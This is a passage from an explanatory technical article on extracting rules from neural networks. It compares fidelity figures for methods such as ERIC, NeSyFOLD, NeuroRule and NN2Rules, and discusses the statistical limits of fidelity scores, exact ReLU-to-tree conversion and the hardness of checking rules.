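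NeSyFOLD seems to produce shorter rules, with 418 conditions against ERIC's 626 on the traffic signs. Retraining the networks with Elite BackProp shortened the rules further, to 99 conditions on the signs, and raised average fidelity to 80%. But these rules describe the retrained network, so if the bank retrained its network to get clearer rules, its customers couldn't be sure that the rules applied to decisions the old network had already made.

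### Searching for formulas in a binary network

Burkhardt and colleagues begin with a network much closer to a truth-table network. Its inputs are black-and-white pixels, and its filters output bits, so converting those outputs loses nothing. Reducing the images to black and white does lose detail, but the network and the rules receive the same reduced images, so this affects accuracy and not fidelity.

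The researchers search for a DNF that imitates each filter, because this lets them fix the maximum number of ANDs in advance, which they set to 40. One could in principle replace every filter with its truth table instead, as the paper notes for single units with binary inputs and outputs.

Each example for the search is a patch of a training image, of the size that the filter reads, paired with the filter's output on it. The search starts with a random formula and repeatedly picks a patch on which the formula is wrong. If the formula outputs 0 and the filter outputs 1, the search removes conditions from one of the ANDs. For example, if the formula is "x1 AND NOT x2" and the filter outputs 1 when both bits are on, removing "NOT x2" corrects the mistake. If the formula outputs 1 and the filter outputs 0, the search adds a condition to an AND that is true for the patch. Some of these choices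 are random, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. The search returns the formula that made the fewest errors on a separate validation set.

The formula can therefore be wrong about patches that never appeared in the images. It can also be wrong about some that did, if 40 ANDs are too few or the search misses a better formula. Listing the table would rule out both errors for a filter with a small fan-in, but is impossible for a filter that reads hundreds of bits.

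Errors can also build up from layer to layer. If each first-layer formula is wrong 2% of the time and a second-layer formula takes 20 of their outputs as input, the chance that at least one input is wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, assuming the errors are independent. A wrong input may not change the second-layer formula's result. Burkhardt and colleagues reduce the problem by training each later formula on the outputs of the earlier formulas, with the network's own outputs as the target, so the later formulas can learn to compensate for earlier mistakes.

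They measured how often the rules agreed with the network on test images, with each network deciding whether an image belonged to one particular class. Agreement was 90% for handwritten digits (MNIST), 93% for items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 73% for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). When they used the same search to imitate the whole network from its inputs and outputs alone, agreement was 86%, 88% and 68%, so looking inside the network raised it by about four or five percentage points. Half of the test images belonged to the class, so if the network output "yes" about half the time, a rule that always output "yes" would agree with it on about 50% of images. The 73% agreement on CIFAR-10 is weak compared with that baseline.

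### Truth tables with missing rows

The method in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* looks even more like a truth-table network, because it ends with a table that a program turns into a DNF, but it gets the table's rows in a different way.

The network's inputs are scores between 0 and 1 for named concepts, such as features of a bird. For each class, a special first layer ranks the concepts by the size of their weights. If γⱼ is the total absolute weight on concept j, the layer multiplies that concept's score by

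exp((γⱼ − γmax)/τ)

where γmax is the largest of these totals and τ is a temperature that the designer sets. The most important concept has a multiplier of 1, and the others have less. Training also penalises the network for spreading importance over many concepts, using the entropy measure that gives the method its name. The paper's authors call this explainable by design, since it constrains both the architecture and the training.

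After training, a program runs the network on a dataset. For each example, it records which of the important concepts score at least 0.5 and whether the network predicts the class. These records become the rows of the table.

Suppose the bank built its table this way from last year's applicants, and none of them was a low earner with a clean record and a guarantor. The network would approve such a person, but the table has no row for that combination. The table's "approve" rows cover only high earners with a clean record, with and without a guarantor, so they simplify to "high income AND no past default", the second analyst's rule from the loan example. A truth-table program would have tried the missing combination even if no such person had ever applied.

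Even with every row present, the table might not describe the network completely, because the network uses information that the table leaves out. Scores of 0.1 and 0.7 for two concepts produce the same row as scores of 0.2 and 0.9, but the network might give different answers for the two pairs. The table also drops every concept with a multiplier below 0.5, although the network still uses it. If three concepts have total weights of 3, 2.5 and 1 and the temperature is 1, their multipliers are 1, 0.61 and 0.14. The table omits the third concept, but that concept can still change the network's answer when the decision is close.

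A final step may also remove rows. The program ranks the positive rows by how many examples they cover and adds them to the formula one at a time, stopping when accuracy on a validation set no longer improves. The rule can therefore omit a rare combination that appeared in the data.

The paper tests fidelity on examples held out from training, using five splits of each dataset. Fidelity was 79.1% for predicting whether intensive-care patients would recover, 90.9% for classifying countries as electoral democracies, 99.6% for telling odd digits from even ones, and 99.9% for identifying 200 species of bird. The results table labels this "out-of-distribution" fidelity, but the held-out examples come from the same datasets as the training examples. An earlier method using heavily pruned networks scored between 52% and 77% on the same tasks.

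The two highest figures are less impressive than they look. In the odd-or-even task, the concepts are the ten digits themselves, so the correct rule is just a list of five digits. In the bird task, the rule for each species should output "no" for about 199 of every 200 images. If the score is averaged over the separate rules, a rule that always output "no" would get about 99.5%.

### NeuroRule: better predictions, but not the network's

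*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) returns to treating the network as a black box. It is unrelated to Setiono's older system of the same name, mentioned in *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). The newer system starts with 100 candidate rule sets and improves them over 200 generations. In each generation, it scores the candidates by how often their output matches the network's, then combines and randomly alters the better ones. Each condition in a rule compares a feature with a threshold or with another feature. Every rule whose conditions hold casts a weighted vote, and a default rule decides when no other rule applies.

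The researchers tested it on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using a small network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They trained the network only on patients whose measurements all fell in the middle of the distribution, and set aside those with extreme values as "out-of-distribution" data. For each dataset, they defined the middle as 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured in-distribution results on middle patients held out for testing.

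The search looks for rules that agree with the network, but the results tables give accuracy against the true diagnoses. In one case, this is enough to work out the agreement. With the 80% split, the breast cancer network was right about every middle patient in the test, so the rules' agreement with it equals their accuracy, 94.7%. For the diabetes data with the same split, the network's accuracy was 74.9% and the rules' was 72.0%, so their agreement could be anywhere from 46.9% to 97.1%.

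Rule sets that evolved only to match the network averaged between 39 and 197 conditions. When Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded shorter rule sets, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 13.9. For breast cancer with the 80% split, the average fell from 38.6 conditions to 1.5, and agreement on middle patients stayed at 94.7%. One or two thresholds can apparently reproduce nearly all of this network's predictions on typical patients. The researchers picked the rule set with the highest in-distribution accuracy from each run, which may make the figures look slightly better than they should.

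For patients with extreme values, the rules that evolved only to match the network were more accurate than the network itself in seven of the nine comparisons. In the breast cancer data with the 80% split, the rules were correct for 90.9% of these patients and the network for 75.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules capture general principles, while the network also fits noise.

This may be right, but the rules must then give a different diagnosis from the network for at least 15.0% of those patients, because the network misdiagnoses about 24 in 100 and the rules about nine. The rules are probably the better predictor, but a hospital that kept using the network and read the rules to learn how the network diagnoses unusual patients would be misled, because the rules would give the correct diagnosis in many cases where the network fails.

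It isn't clear how much the network contributed to the rules. The researchers also evolved rules directly from the true diagnoses, and these were right about 89.2% of the same extreme patients. Most of the advantage over the network therefore seems to come from the form of the rules. A condition such as "this measurement is above 20" gives the same answer at 25 and at 250, which may be the right way to extrapolate when high values indicate disease. But on the breast cancer data with the 95% split, the network was right about 98.7% of extreme patients and the rules about 93.3%.

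In an earlier study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) extracted rules from networks that had learned to recognise simple formal languages. The rules sometimes outperformed the networks. A short set of rules determines the correct answer in such a language, so an extraction method that favours simple rules can find the right ones even if the network has learned them imperfectly.

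Kodavanti and colleagues also tried the method without any patient data. They drew random values within each feature's range, had the network label them, and evolved rules from the labelled examples. On the middle breast cancer patients with the 80% split, agreement with the network fell from 94.7% to 92.7%. Random combinations of measurements often describe patients who don't exist, and the rules had to match the network on those cases too. The researchers think the network's decisions there are inaccurate, which matters little for real patients but makes the rules worse.

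Some recent systems extract rules that are approximate by design. *Bern2Edge* (2026) extracts rules from networks built with Bernstein polynomials, which are smooth curves with adjustable coefficients. It limits rules to a depth of two and uses a purity threshold of 0.85, which suggests that it keeps rules even when some of the cases they cover belong to another class. The paper reports a modest loss of accuracy in exchange for rules written as conditions on the original input features.

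### The measured figures side by side

| Method | Network | Fidelity, and what it was measured on | Size of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC, in the comparison by Padalkar and colleagues | VGG16 | 89% (2 kinds of room), 65% (5), 39% (10), 73% (43 traffic signs) | 52, 171, 208 and 626 conditions |
| ERIC, as used by Ngan and colleagues | VGG16 trained with Elite BackProp | 91.1% (faces), 97.9% (lung fluid), 99.7% (COVID-19); split not stated | At most 3 conditions per rule |
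| NeSyFOLD (Padalkar and colleagues) | VGG16 | 93%, 67%, 46% and 75% on test images, in the same order as the first row | 28, 131, 131 and 418 conditions |
| NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp (Padalkar and colleagues) | The same networks, retrained | 93%, 70%, 49% and 85% on test images, in the same order | 12, 30, 65 and 99 conditions |
| Local search (Burkhardt and colleagues) | Small binary convolutional network | 90% (MNIST), 93% (Fashion-MNIST), 73% (CIFAR-10) on test images | Up to 40 ANDs per formula |
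| Empirical truth table (*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*) | Network with an entropy-based first layer | 79.1% (intensive care), 90.9% (democracies), 99.6% (odd or even), 99.9% (birds) on held-out examples | One DNF per class |
| NeuroRule (Kodavanti and colleagues) | Two hidden layers, 32 and 16 units | 94.7% (breast cancer, 80% split, held-out middle patients), worked out from accuracy | 38.6 conditions on average, or 1.5 with a reward for brevity |

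The methods can't be ranked by these percentages, because almost no two rows share both a task and a network. Agreement by chance is far more likely with two classes than with 43. The networks in the Elite BackProp rows were trained in a way that made extraction easier. The 85% for traffic signs has a standard deviation of 13 points over five runs.

The sizes of the rule sets are also hard to compare. A formula limited to forty ANDs can still contain hundreds of literals, and the limit applies to each formula separately. The counts for ERIC and NeSyFOLD leave out the convolutional layers that a computer must run before checking any condition, whereas NeuroRule's conditions refer directly to a patient's measurements.

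A high fidelity percentage may also be the wrong kind of evidence for someone who needs a guarantee. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as a statement about a network that either holds for every input or fails for at least one. By that standard, rule sets with 99.7% and 39% fidelity both fail as complete descriptions of their networks.

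## What does a high fidelity score fail to show?

Many users don't need a complete description of a network. For them, 99% fidelity may be enough, depending on which inputs make up the remaining 1% and what they want to infer from the agreement.

### What a test sample can rule out

Suppose an analyst tests the bank's extracted rules on 1,000 applications, picked independently and at random, and the rules match the network on every one. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 disagreements in a million decisions.

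If n records show no disagreements, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million records with no disagreements. Ngan and colleagues had 80 validation images for their lung-fluid task, and even agreement on all 80 would have been consistent with a disagreement rate as high as 3.7%.

The calculation assumes that nobody used the test records to choose the rules. If the analyst fits fifty rule sets and keeps the one that scores best on those records, some of its score is luck, and the analyst needs fresh records to measure how much.

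The limit also applies only to the population the sample came from. For a system that takes a series of actions, the right population isn't obvious. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, points out that one could measure agreement in the situations the original system encounters or in those its imitation encounters. These sets of situations diverge because a different action leads to a different next situation.

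In one experiment Bewley describes, decision trees imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees scored above 99.9% on unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. If a tree departs from the original program on average once in 1,000 decisions, and the departures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one departure in a run of 1,000 decisions. A single departure may put the car in a position the tree's training data didn't cover.

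### Disagreements concentrated in one group

Overall fidelity is an average, so it can hide a group for which the rules are much less faithful. If overall fidelity is f and a group makes up a share w of the data, the group's fidelity can be as low as 1 − (1 − f)/w, or zero if that number is negative. With 99% overall fidelity, the minimum is 95% for a group that makes up a fifth of the data, 80% for one that makes up 5%, and zero for one that makes up 1%. The second analyst's loan rule would be an example of the last case if one applicant in a hundred were a low earner with a clean record and a guarantor.

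A random sample of 1,000 applicants would contain only about ten members of such a group. If the rules matched the network on all ten, the disagreement rate within the group could still be as high as 26%. To lower that limit to 1%, the rules would have to match the network on all of 299 members, so the analyst would need to test about 30,000 random applicants or deliberately seek out members of the group.

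Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such differences in four real datasets. They trained neural networks and then fitted surrogates to them, using small decision trees and additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. In one dataset, of about 20,000 law students, the network predicted who would pass the bar exam. Among five racial groups, the lowest fidelity was 11.5 percentage points below average with the tree and 13.5 points below with the additive model, although none of the models received race as an input.

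On the other three datasets, the shortfall never exceeded 1.2 points. Those datasets had only two groups each, and the worst of five groups will tend to look worse than the worst of two, so the law-school figures may partly reflect the number of groups. The complexity of the original model also seems to matter. When Balagopalan and colleagues replaced the law-school network with logistic regression, a much simpler model, the shortfalls dropped to 3.7 and 0.9 points. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), which compares six explanation methods on three datasets, likewise finds differences between groups more often when the original model is complex and non-linear.

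Giving the tree equal numbers of training examples from each group didn't reliably reduce the differences between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues also show that a surrogate with high overall fidelity can misrepresent how fairly a model treats different groups.

The same problem arises when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was for the bird species. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, mentions researchers who calculate fidelity separately for each class when the data is unbalanced. A rule that always output "no" would then score 100% for the "no" class and 0% for the "yes" class.

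### How accurate can faithful rules be?

The limits that the two accuracies place on fidelity also work in reverse. Let a be the network's accuracy and f the rules' fidelity, both on the same inputs. The two accuracies can differ by at most 1 − f, so the rules' accuracy lies between a + f − 1 and a + 1 − f. Fidelity must also be at least the sum of the two accuracies minus one, so the rules' accuracy can't exceed 1 + f − a. The smaller of the two upper limits applies, which gives

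a + f − 1 ≤ accuracy of the rules ≤ 1 − |a − f|

Suppose the network is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants and the rules give the opposite answer for 50. The rules are then right about 850 applicants if the network is right about all 50, and about 950 if it is wrong about all 50. So with a = 0.90 and f = 0.95, the rules' accuracy can be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. If a simple model trained directly on the bank's data is right 88% of the time, the rules might be more accurate than the network or less accurate than the simple model, and we can't tell which from the fidelity score.

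Whether a disagreement between the rules and the network is welcome depends on what the rules are for. Zhou separated two goals, which are to produce a good, readable classifier (extraction "using" networks) and to understand the network (extraction "for" networks). These goals conflicted in his own work. An algorithm he published with colleagues produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another, and the usual criteria didn't settle which was better. Bewley agrees that each goal needs its own measure and sees no coherent compromise between the two.

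That may be too strict when fidelity is very high. If fidelity is f, the rules' accuracy can differ from the network's by at most 1 − f. At 99.9% fidelity, the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points, so a user loses little by choosing either aim. The conflict matters more when the rules have to be short and fidelity is closer to 90%.

### Close imitations that lose the network's advantage

A network is usually worth the trouble only because it predicts somewhat better than a simple model. A surrogate can match most of what the network does and miss exactly that part. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, demonstrates this with networks that predict quantities, where there is no simple count of agreements. The study uses R² instead:

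R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the target)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Fidelity measures how well a model matches the network's predictions, and accuracy measures how well it matches the true values. Each experiment compares a neural network, a linear model fitted to the true values, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions.

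The first case checks the method. The true values follow the curve x·sin(x) with some noise, and no straight line fits them well. The network's accuracy was 0.98, while the surrogate's fidelity and accuracy were both about zero, so the low fidelity score was a correct sign that the surrogate was useless.

The second example uses records of medical insurance costs. The surrogate had a high fidelity of 0.92, but against the true costs it scored only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the ordinary linear model. Leaving 8% of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained was apparently enough to lose the network's entire advantage over the linear model.

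This result is partly due to the design. A linear surrogate can't reproduce non-linear patterns, and ordinary linear regression already has the smallest squared error of any linear model on its training data. Rules can represent non-linear patterns, so they need not fail in this way, but they might if the network's advantage comes from rare combinations of features that a short rule set leaves out.

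The third experiment uses California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of homes by income, then tested them on that range and on the lowest and highest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle range and the highest tenth, but only 0.289 in the lowest. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller in the highest tenth. Fidelity hardly changed between those two groups, even though the network became the worse predictor, because fidelity is calculated without the true prices.

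### The same answers for different reasons

Two models may agree simply because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of the inputs of a yes/no task, they must agree on at least 80%, however differently they work. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of fidelity, using terms from earlier work. External fidelity is agreement on outputs, which is what "fidelity" has meant so far. Internal fidelity is agreement in how the models reach their outputs, and high external fidelity doesn't guarantee it.

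Suppose the bank's network also received each applicant's age, but age had no effect on its decisions. Suppose too that last year everyone with a guarantor was under 25 and everyone without one was older. A rule with "under 25" in place of "guarantor" would match the network on all of last year's records. But if a 40-year-old with a low income and a clean record then found a guarantor, the network would approve her loan while the rule would predict a refusal.

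One way to measure internal fidelity is to rank the features by importance in each model and compare the rankings. Kendall's τ is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the network's ranking is (income, past default, guarantor) and the rules' ranking is (past default, income, guarantor), two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes a simpler measure, the average overlap between the two models' most important features.

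These measures can miss large differences. The two features are equally important in "high income AND guarantor" and "high income OR guarantor", but the rules give opposite answers for everyone who has only one of the two. Bonasera and Carrizosa also warn that importance scores can mislead when features are correlated. For rules that summarise a large collection of decision trees, they propose counting the trees that have at least one complete path among the rules. This checks the structure directly but leniently, since a tree with eight paths counts as represented even if the rules contain only one of them. The check can't be applied to an ordinary neural network, which has no such paths.

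Recent evidence suggests that language models can agree much more on their answers than on their reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models to find out when a model whose internals researchers can inspect may stand in for one whose internals they can't. On 3,270 yes/no reading questions, they measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much this preference changed. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 for the preferences, 0.45 for the effects of deleting a sentence, and 0.17 for the effects of deleting a single word.

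The models agreed on answers partly because both got the question right. When the correct answer was "yes", the correlations were 0.50 for preferences and 0.43 for sentence deletions, and when it was "no" they were 0.41 and 0.43. Chlenski and colleagues compared separately trained models, so their figures don't apply to rules fitted to a particular network. The same test would work for such rules, by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the rules and the network respond alike.

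Exact rules pass that test for every change that stays within their domain. They may still reach their answers through different steps than the network. For example, the four-bit filter's rule checks four literals instead of computing weighted sums as the network does.

### When an approximation is enough

Surrogate rules are still useful when it doesn't matter which individuals they get wrong. If the bank only wants to estimate how many applicants its network would approve next year, rules with 99% fidelity on next year's population are enough, because the rules' approval rate can differ from the network's by at most one percentage point.

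Surrogates are also useful for finding things to check. If a rule implies that the network refuses almost everyone who has recently moved house, an analyst can run the network on those applicants and count the refusals. If the rule is wrong, the analyst loses some time, but there is no further harm as long as the final conclusion rests on the network's own outputs. Bewley compares a surrogate used in this way to a scientific instrument. A surrogate can miss a problem, so finding nothing suspicious in the rules is weak evidence that the network has no faults.

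Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, built a tool that shows how faithful each rule is to the original model and how many records it covers, and lets users set limits on both. A data scientist can use it to look for groups in which the original model makes many errors and to see how far to trust each rule. Seven experts from a private banking company tried the tool on financial data.

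Rudin complained that users can't tell when an explanation is wrong. Anyone who can run the network can partly address this by comparing its output with the rules' output for the case at hand and discarding the rules' explanation when the two differ. This doesn't help the loan applicant with no guarantor, because the second analyst's rule and the network both refuse her. A surrogate is least suitable for telling individuals what they could have done differently, unless someone checks each suggestion on the network. A proof about a surrogate also doesn't automatically apply to the network.

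### What to report with a fidelity score

A report of a fidelity score should state which population the score refers to, how many test records were used, and whether anyone used those records to fit or choose the rules. It should also give a margin of error and separate scores for each class and for any group that matters. If the rules are meant to replace the network, readers also need the accuracy of the rules, the network, and a simple model trained directly on the data, all measured on the same records.

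For regression, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends R² in its *Annexe 3* as a measure of how well a surrogate approximates the original model. The insurance example shows why accuracy against the true values should be reported alongside it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises authors to flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, and to report where it disagrees with surrogates fitted to smaller neighbourhoods. Anyone who claims that the rules show why the network decides as it does should test that claim separately, as Chlenski and colleagues recommend for language models.

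The most informative addition may be a description of the disagreements themselves. For the second analyst's rule, it could be short:

*We tested the rule on 10,000 applications chosen at random from last year's, none of which we had used to fit it. It disagreed with the network on 100 of them (1%, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 1.2%). All 100 applicants had a low income, no past default and a guarantor. The network approved them and the rule refused them. The sample contained no other applicants of this kind.*

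A reader of that note could fix the rule by adding the missing condition, but would have no reason to look for it if the report gave only "99% fidelity".

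## Can rules extracted from an ordinary network be exact?

One extra condition would close the fidelity gap in the second analyst's rule. *NN2Rules*, by Lal and Mithal, extracts a full list of rules that always returns the network's answer, though the list can get long. It is a counterexample to some researchers' view that extracting rules after training always leaves such a gap, which Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, calls "irreducible".

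### Splitting a network into linear pieces

NN2Rules needs categorical inputs, meaning each feature takes one value from a fixed list. We must first divide a numerical feature such as income into ranges. ReLU only replaces negative sums with zero, so once we know which neurons have positive sums, the network's final total is a weighted sum of the inputs.

Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe. Its colour is red or yellow, its size is small, medium or big, and each of these five values has its own bit. The network has two hidden neurons:

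n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

It predicts "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is positive.

For a yellow tomato, the sum inside n₁ is at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, and the sum inside n₂ is at most 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. Both neurons therefore output 0 whatever the size. For a red tomato, both sums are 0 if it is small and 1 if it is medium or big, so each neuron's output is simply medium + big. Colour alone settles which linear formula applies, and the formula for red tomatoes gives two rules: "red and medium" means ripe, and so does "red and big". Everything else is unripe. Running the network on all six kinds of tomato confirms this:

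| Tomato | n₁ | n₂ | n₁ + n₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, small | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |
| Red, medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ripe |
| Red, big | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ripe |
| Yellow, small | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |
| Yellow, medium | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |
| Yellow, big | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |

Five bits allow 32 strings, but only these six describe a real tomato, and the guarantee covers only them.

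In a deeper network, the program works forward one layer at a time. Within each region found so far, a neuron in the next layer is again a weighted sum of the inputs, so the program finds which feature values make this sum positive and splits the region further if necessary.

The program always adds conditions in the same order, such as colour before size, and stops when the remaining features can no longer change the result. This makes it easy to combine the rules of several neurons. "Red" and "red, small" are compatible because one is the beginning of the other, while "yellow" and "red, small" contradict each other. Without a fixed order, ten neurons with 100 rules each would give 100¹⁰ combinations to check. But the fixed order also splits some rules into several. If ripeness depended only on size, a list that starts with colour would still need one rule for big red tomatoes and another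 for big yellow ones.

### The full list and a shorter one

Lal and Mithal tested the method on four public datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of six and three neurons. They extracted rules only for the answer "yes", so an input that satisfies none of them gets a "no". They also made a shorter list by dropping rules that applied to no training example, and compared this list with TREPAN's decision tree.

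| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in full list (100% fidelity) | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Fidelity of TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

On the income data, the shortened list has less than a twentieth of the rules and still matches the network on 99.2% of test cases. It does better than TREPAN on three datasets, though only barely on one, and worse on the fourth. The comparison may be unfair to TREPAN, because Lal and Mithal used a simplified version that learns only from the training examples, without the made-up examples that the original algorithm sends to the network.

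Dropping a "yes" rule can only change a "yes" into a "no". So if a bank shortens the list this way, the network would still approve everyone the list approves, but it might also approve some people the list refuses.

The dropped rules matter more to someone investigating the network's mistakes, because only the full list is sure to reproduce all of them. On nursery applications that the network got wrong, the shortened list matched the network only 53.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for TREPAN. On the car dataset, the figures were 53.8% and 38.5%, although those percentages are consistent with a total of only 13 mistakes. On the other two datasets, the shortened list matched more than 93% of the network's mistakes and did better than TREPAN.

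These networks are small enough that exact rules don't require a clever method. The income network has nine hidden neurons, and a computer could run it on all 108,864 possible inputs. NN2Rules produces a shorter list, but it still has about seven times as many rules as there are distinct "yes" examples in the training data (1,793), which is more than most people would want to read.

### The equivalent decision tree

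Exact conversion is also possible when the inputs are numerical. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) turns a ReLU network into a tree that gives the same output for every input. Each branching point tests whether one hidden neuron's weighted sum is positive. Once we know which first-layer neurons are on, we can write the second layer's sums as linear functions of the network's inputs and test those. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the output. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent tree. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) also give algorithms for building one.

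The tree has one level of tests for each hidden neuron, so a network with d hidden neurons can produce a tree with up to 2ᵈ leaves. Aytekin notes that 64 filters in the first layer alone lead to 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Many of these branches may be impossible. One of Aytekin's networks has four hidden neurons and was trained to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 leaves, but 11 of them lie on contradictory paths, such as one that requires x to be both below −1.16 and at least 0.32. The other five leaves each give a formula. For x above 1, the formula is 3.47x − 2.83, which gives 4.11 for x = 2 but 31.87 for x = 10, where the right answer is 100. Anyone reading the tree can find this error without testing the network at 10.

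That tree is readable because the network has a single input. With a hundred inputs, each test compares a weighted sum of up to a hundred numbers with zero, which is much harder to interpret than a literal such as "no past default". NN2Rules avoids weighted sums in its rules, but it produces a longer model. The income network's nine hidden neurons give a tree of at most 512 leaves, while the full NN2Rules list for that network has 12,802 entries.

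Pruning impossible branches can still leave too many. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) restates bounds by Montúfar and colleagues on the number of linear regions in a ReLU network. For two inputs and three hidden layers of eight neurons each, the upper bound is 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, and some networks of this shape have at least 9,216. Each additional eight-neuron layer multiplies the lower figure by 16. A trained network may have far fewer regions, but its designer can't assume it will.

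A network can also be a deliberately compact way to store a huge tree. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, designed networks in which M neurons represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. With thirty neurons, the tree would have more than a billion leaves, so writing it out would lose the compactness.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) describes the complete conversion as intractable in practice and builds only the branches that the available data reaches. The paper still calls the resulting tree equivalent to the network. This equivalence can hold only in the regions the data reached, because the tree has no branch for an input that switches on a new combination of neurons. An analyst who can run the network can detect such an input by checking which neurons are on.

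### Why some exact rules have to be long

For some functions, every exact DNF is enormous. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when an odd number of its input bits are on. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, show how to build this from ReLU neurons. With three bits, of which s are on, the formula is

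ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. For 30 bits, the same pattern needs 30 hidden neurons. But flipping any single bit changes the answer, so each AND in an exact DNF has to mention all 30 bits and covers only one input. The DNF needs 2²⁹ ANDs, or about 537 million, and no extraction method can shorten it. A tree that tests how many bits are on would need only 31 leaves, so the length depends heavily on which conditions the rules may use.

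Even when short rules exist, finding or checking them may be hard. An early paper on this question is Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996). More recently, Wurm proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking given rules is co-NP-complete for both ReLU and Boolean networks. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but no known polynomial-time algorithm always finds one or establishes that none exists.

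Wurm's proof for ReLU networks turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. The problem gives a list of clauses, each an OR of three literals, and asks whether any assignment of yes/no values makes every clause true. The network has one node per clause that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if not. A final node adds these outputs, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and turns any negative result into 0. With 100 clauses, it outputs 100 − 99 = 1 if all are true, and 0 if any is false. The rule "the output is always below 1" is correct exactly when the problem has no solution. A fast way to check rules for every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

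The same puzzle limits extraction. A program can easily tell whether a DNF is ever true, because any AND that doesn't contradict itself gives an input that makes the DNF true. If a program could quickly convert every network into an exact DNF, it could quickly solve the puzzle by building the network, converting it and looking for such an AND.

Shrinking the network before extracting the rules doesn't avoid the problem in general. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even with only one input. All these hardness results concern the worst case, and networks trained in practice may be easier.

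### Training neurons to become logical connectives

An alternative is to train the network so that each neuron computes something simple. Leandro does this with Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement's truth value can be any number from 0 to 1. NOT x is 1 − x, x AND y is max(0, x + y − 1), and x OR y is min(1, x + y). When x and y are 0 or 1, these match ordinary NOT, AND and OR.

Each neuron in a Łukasiewicz network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron has p weights of 1, n weights of −1 and no others. It computes AND if the constant is 1 − p and OR if the constant is n, with the negatively weighted inputs negated. For example, a neuron with a weight of 1 on "high income" and −1 on "past default" computes "high income AND no past default" if the constant is 0, and "high income OR no past default" if it is 1.

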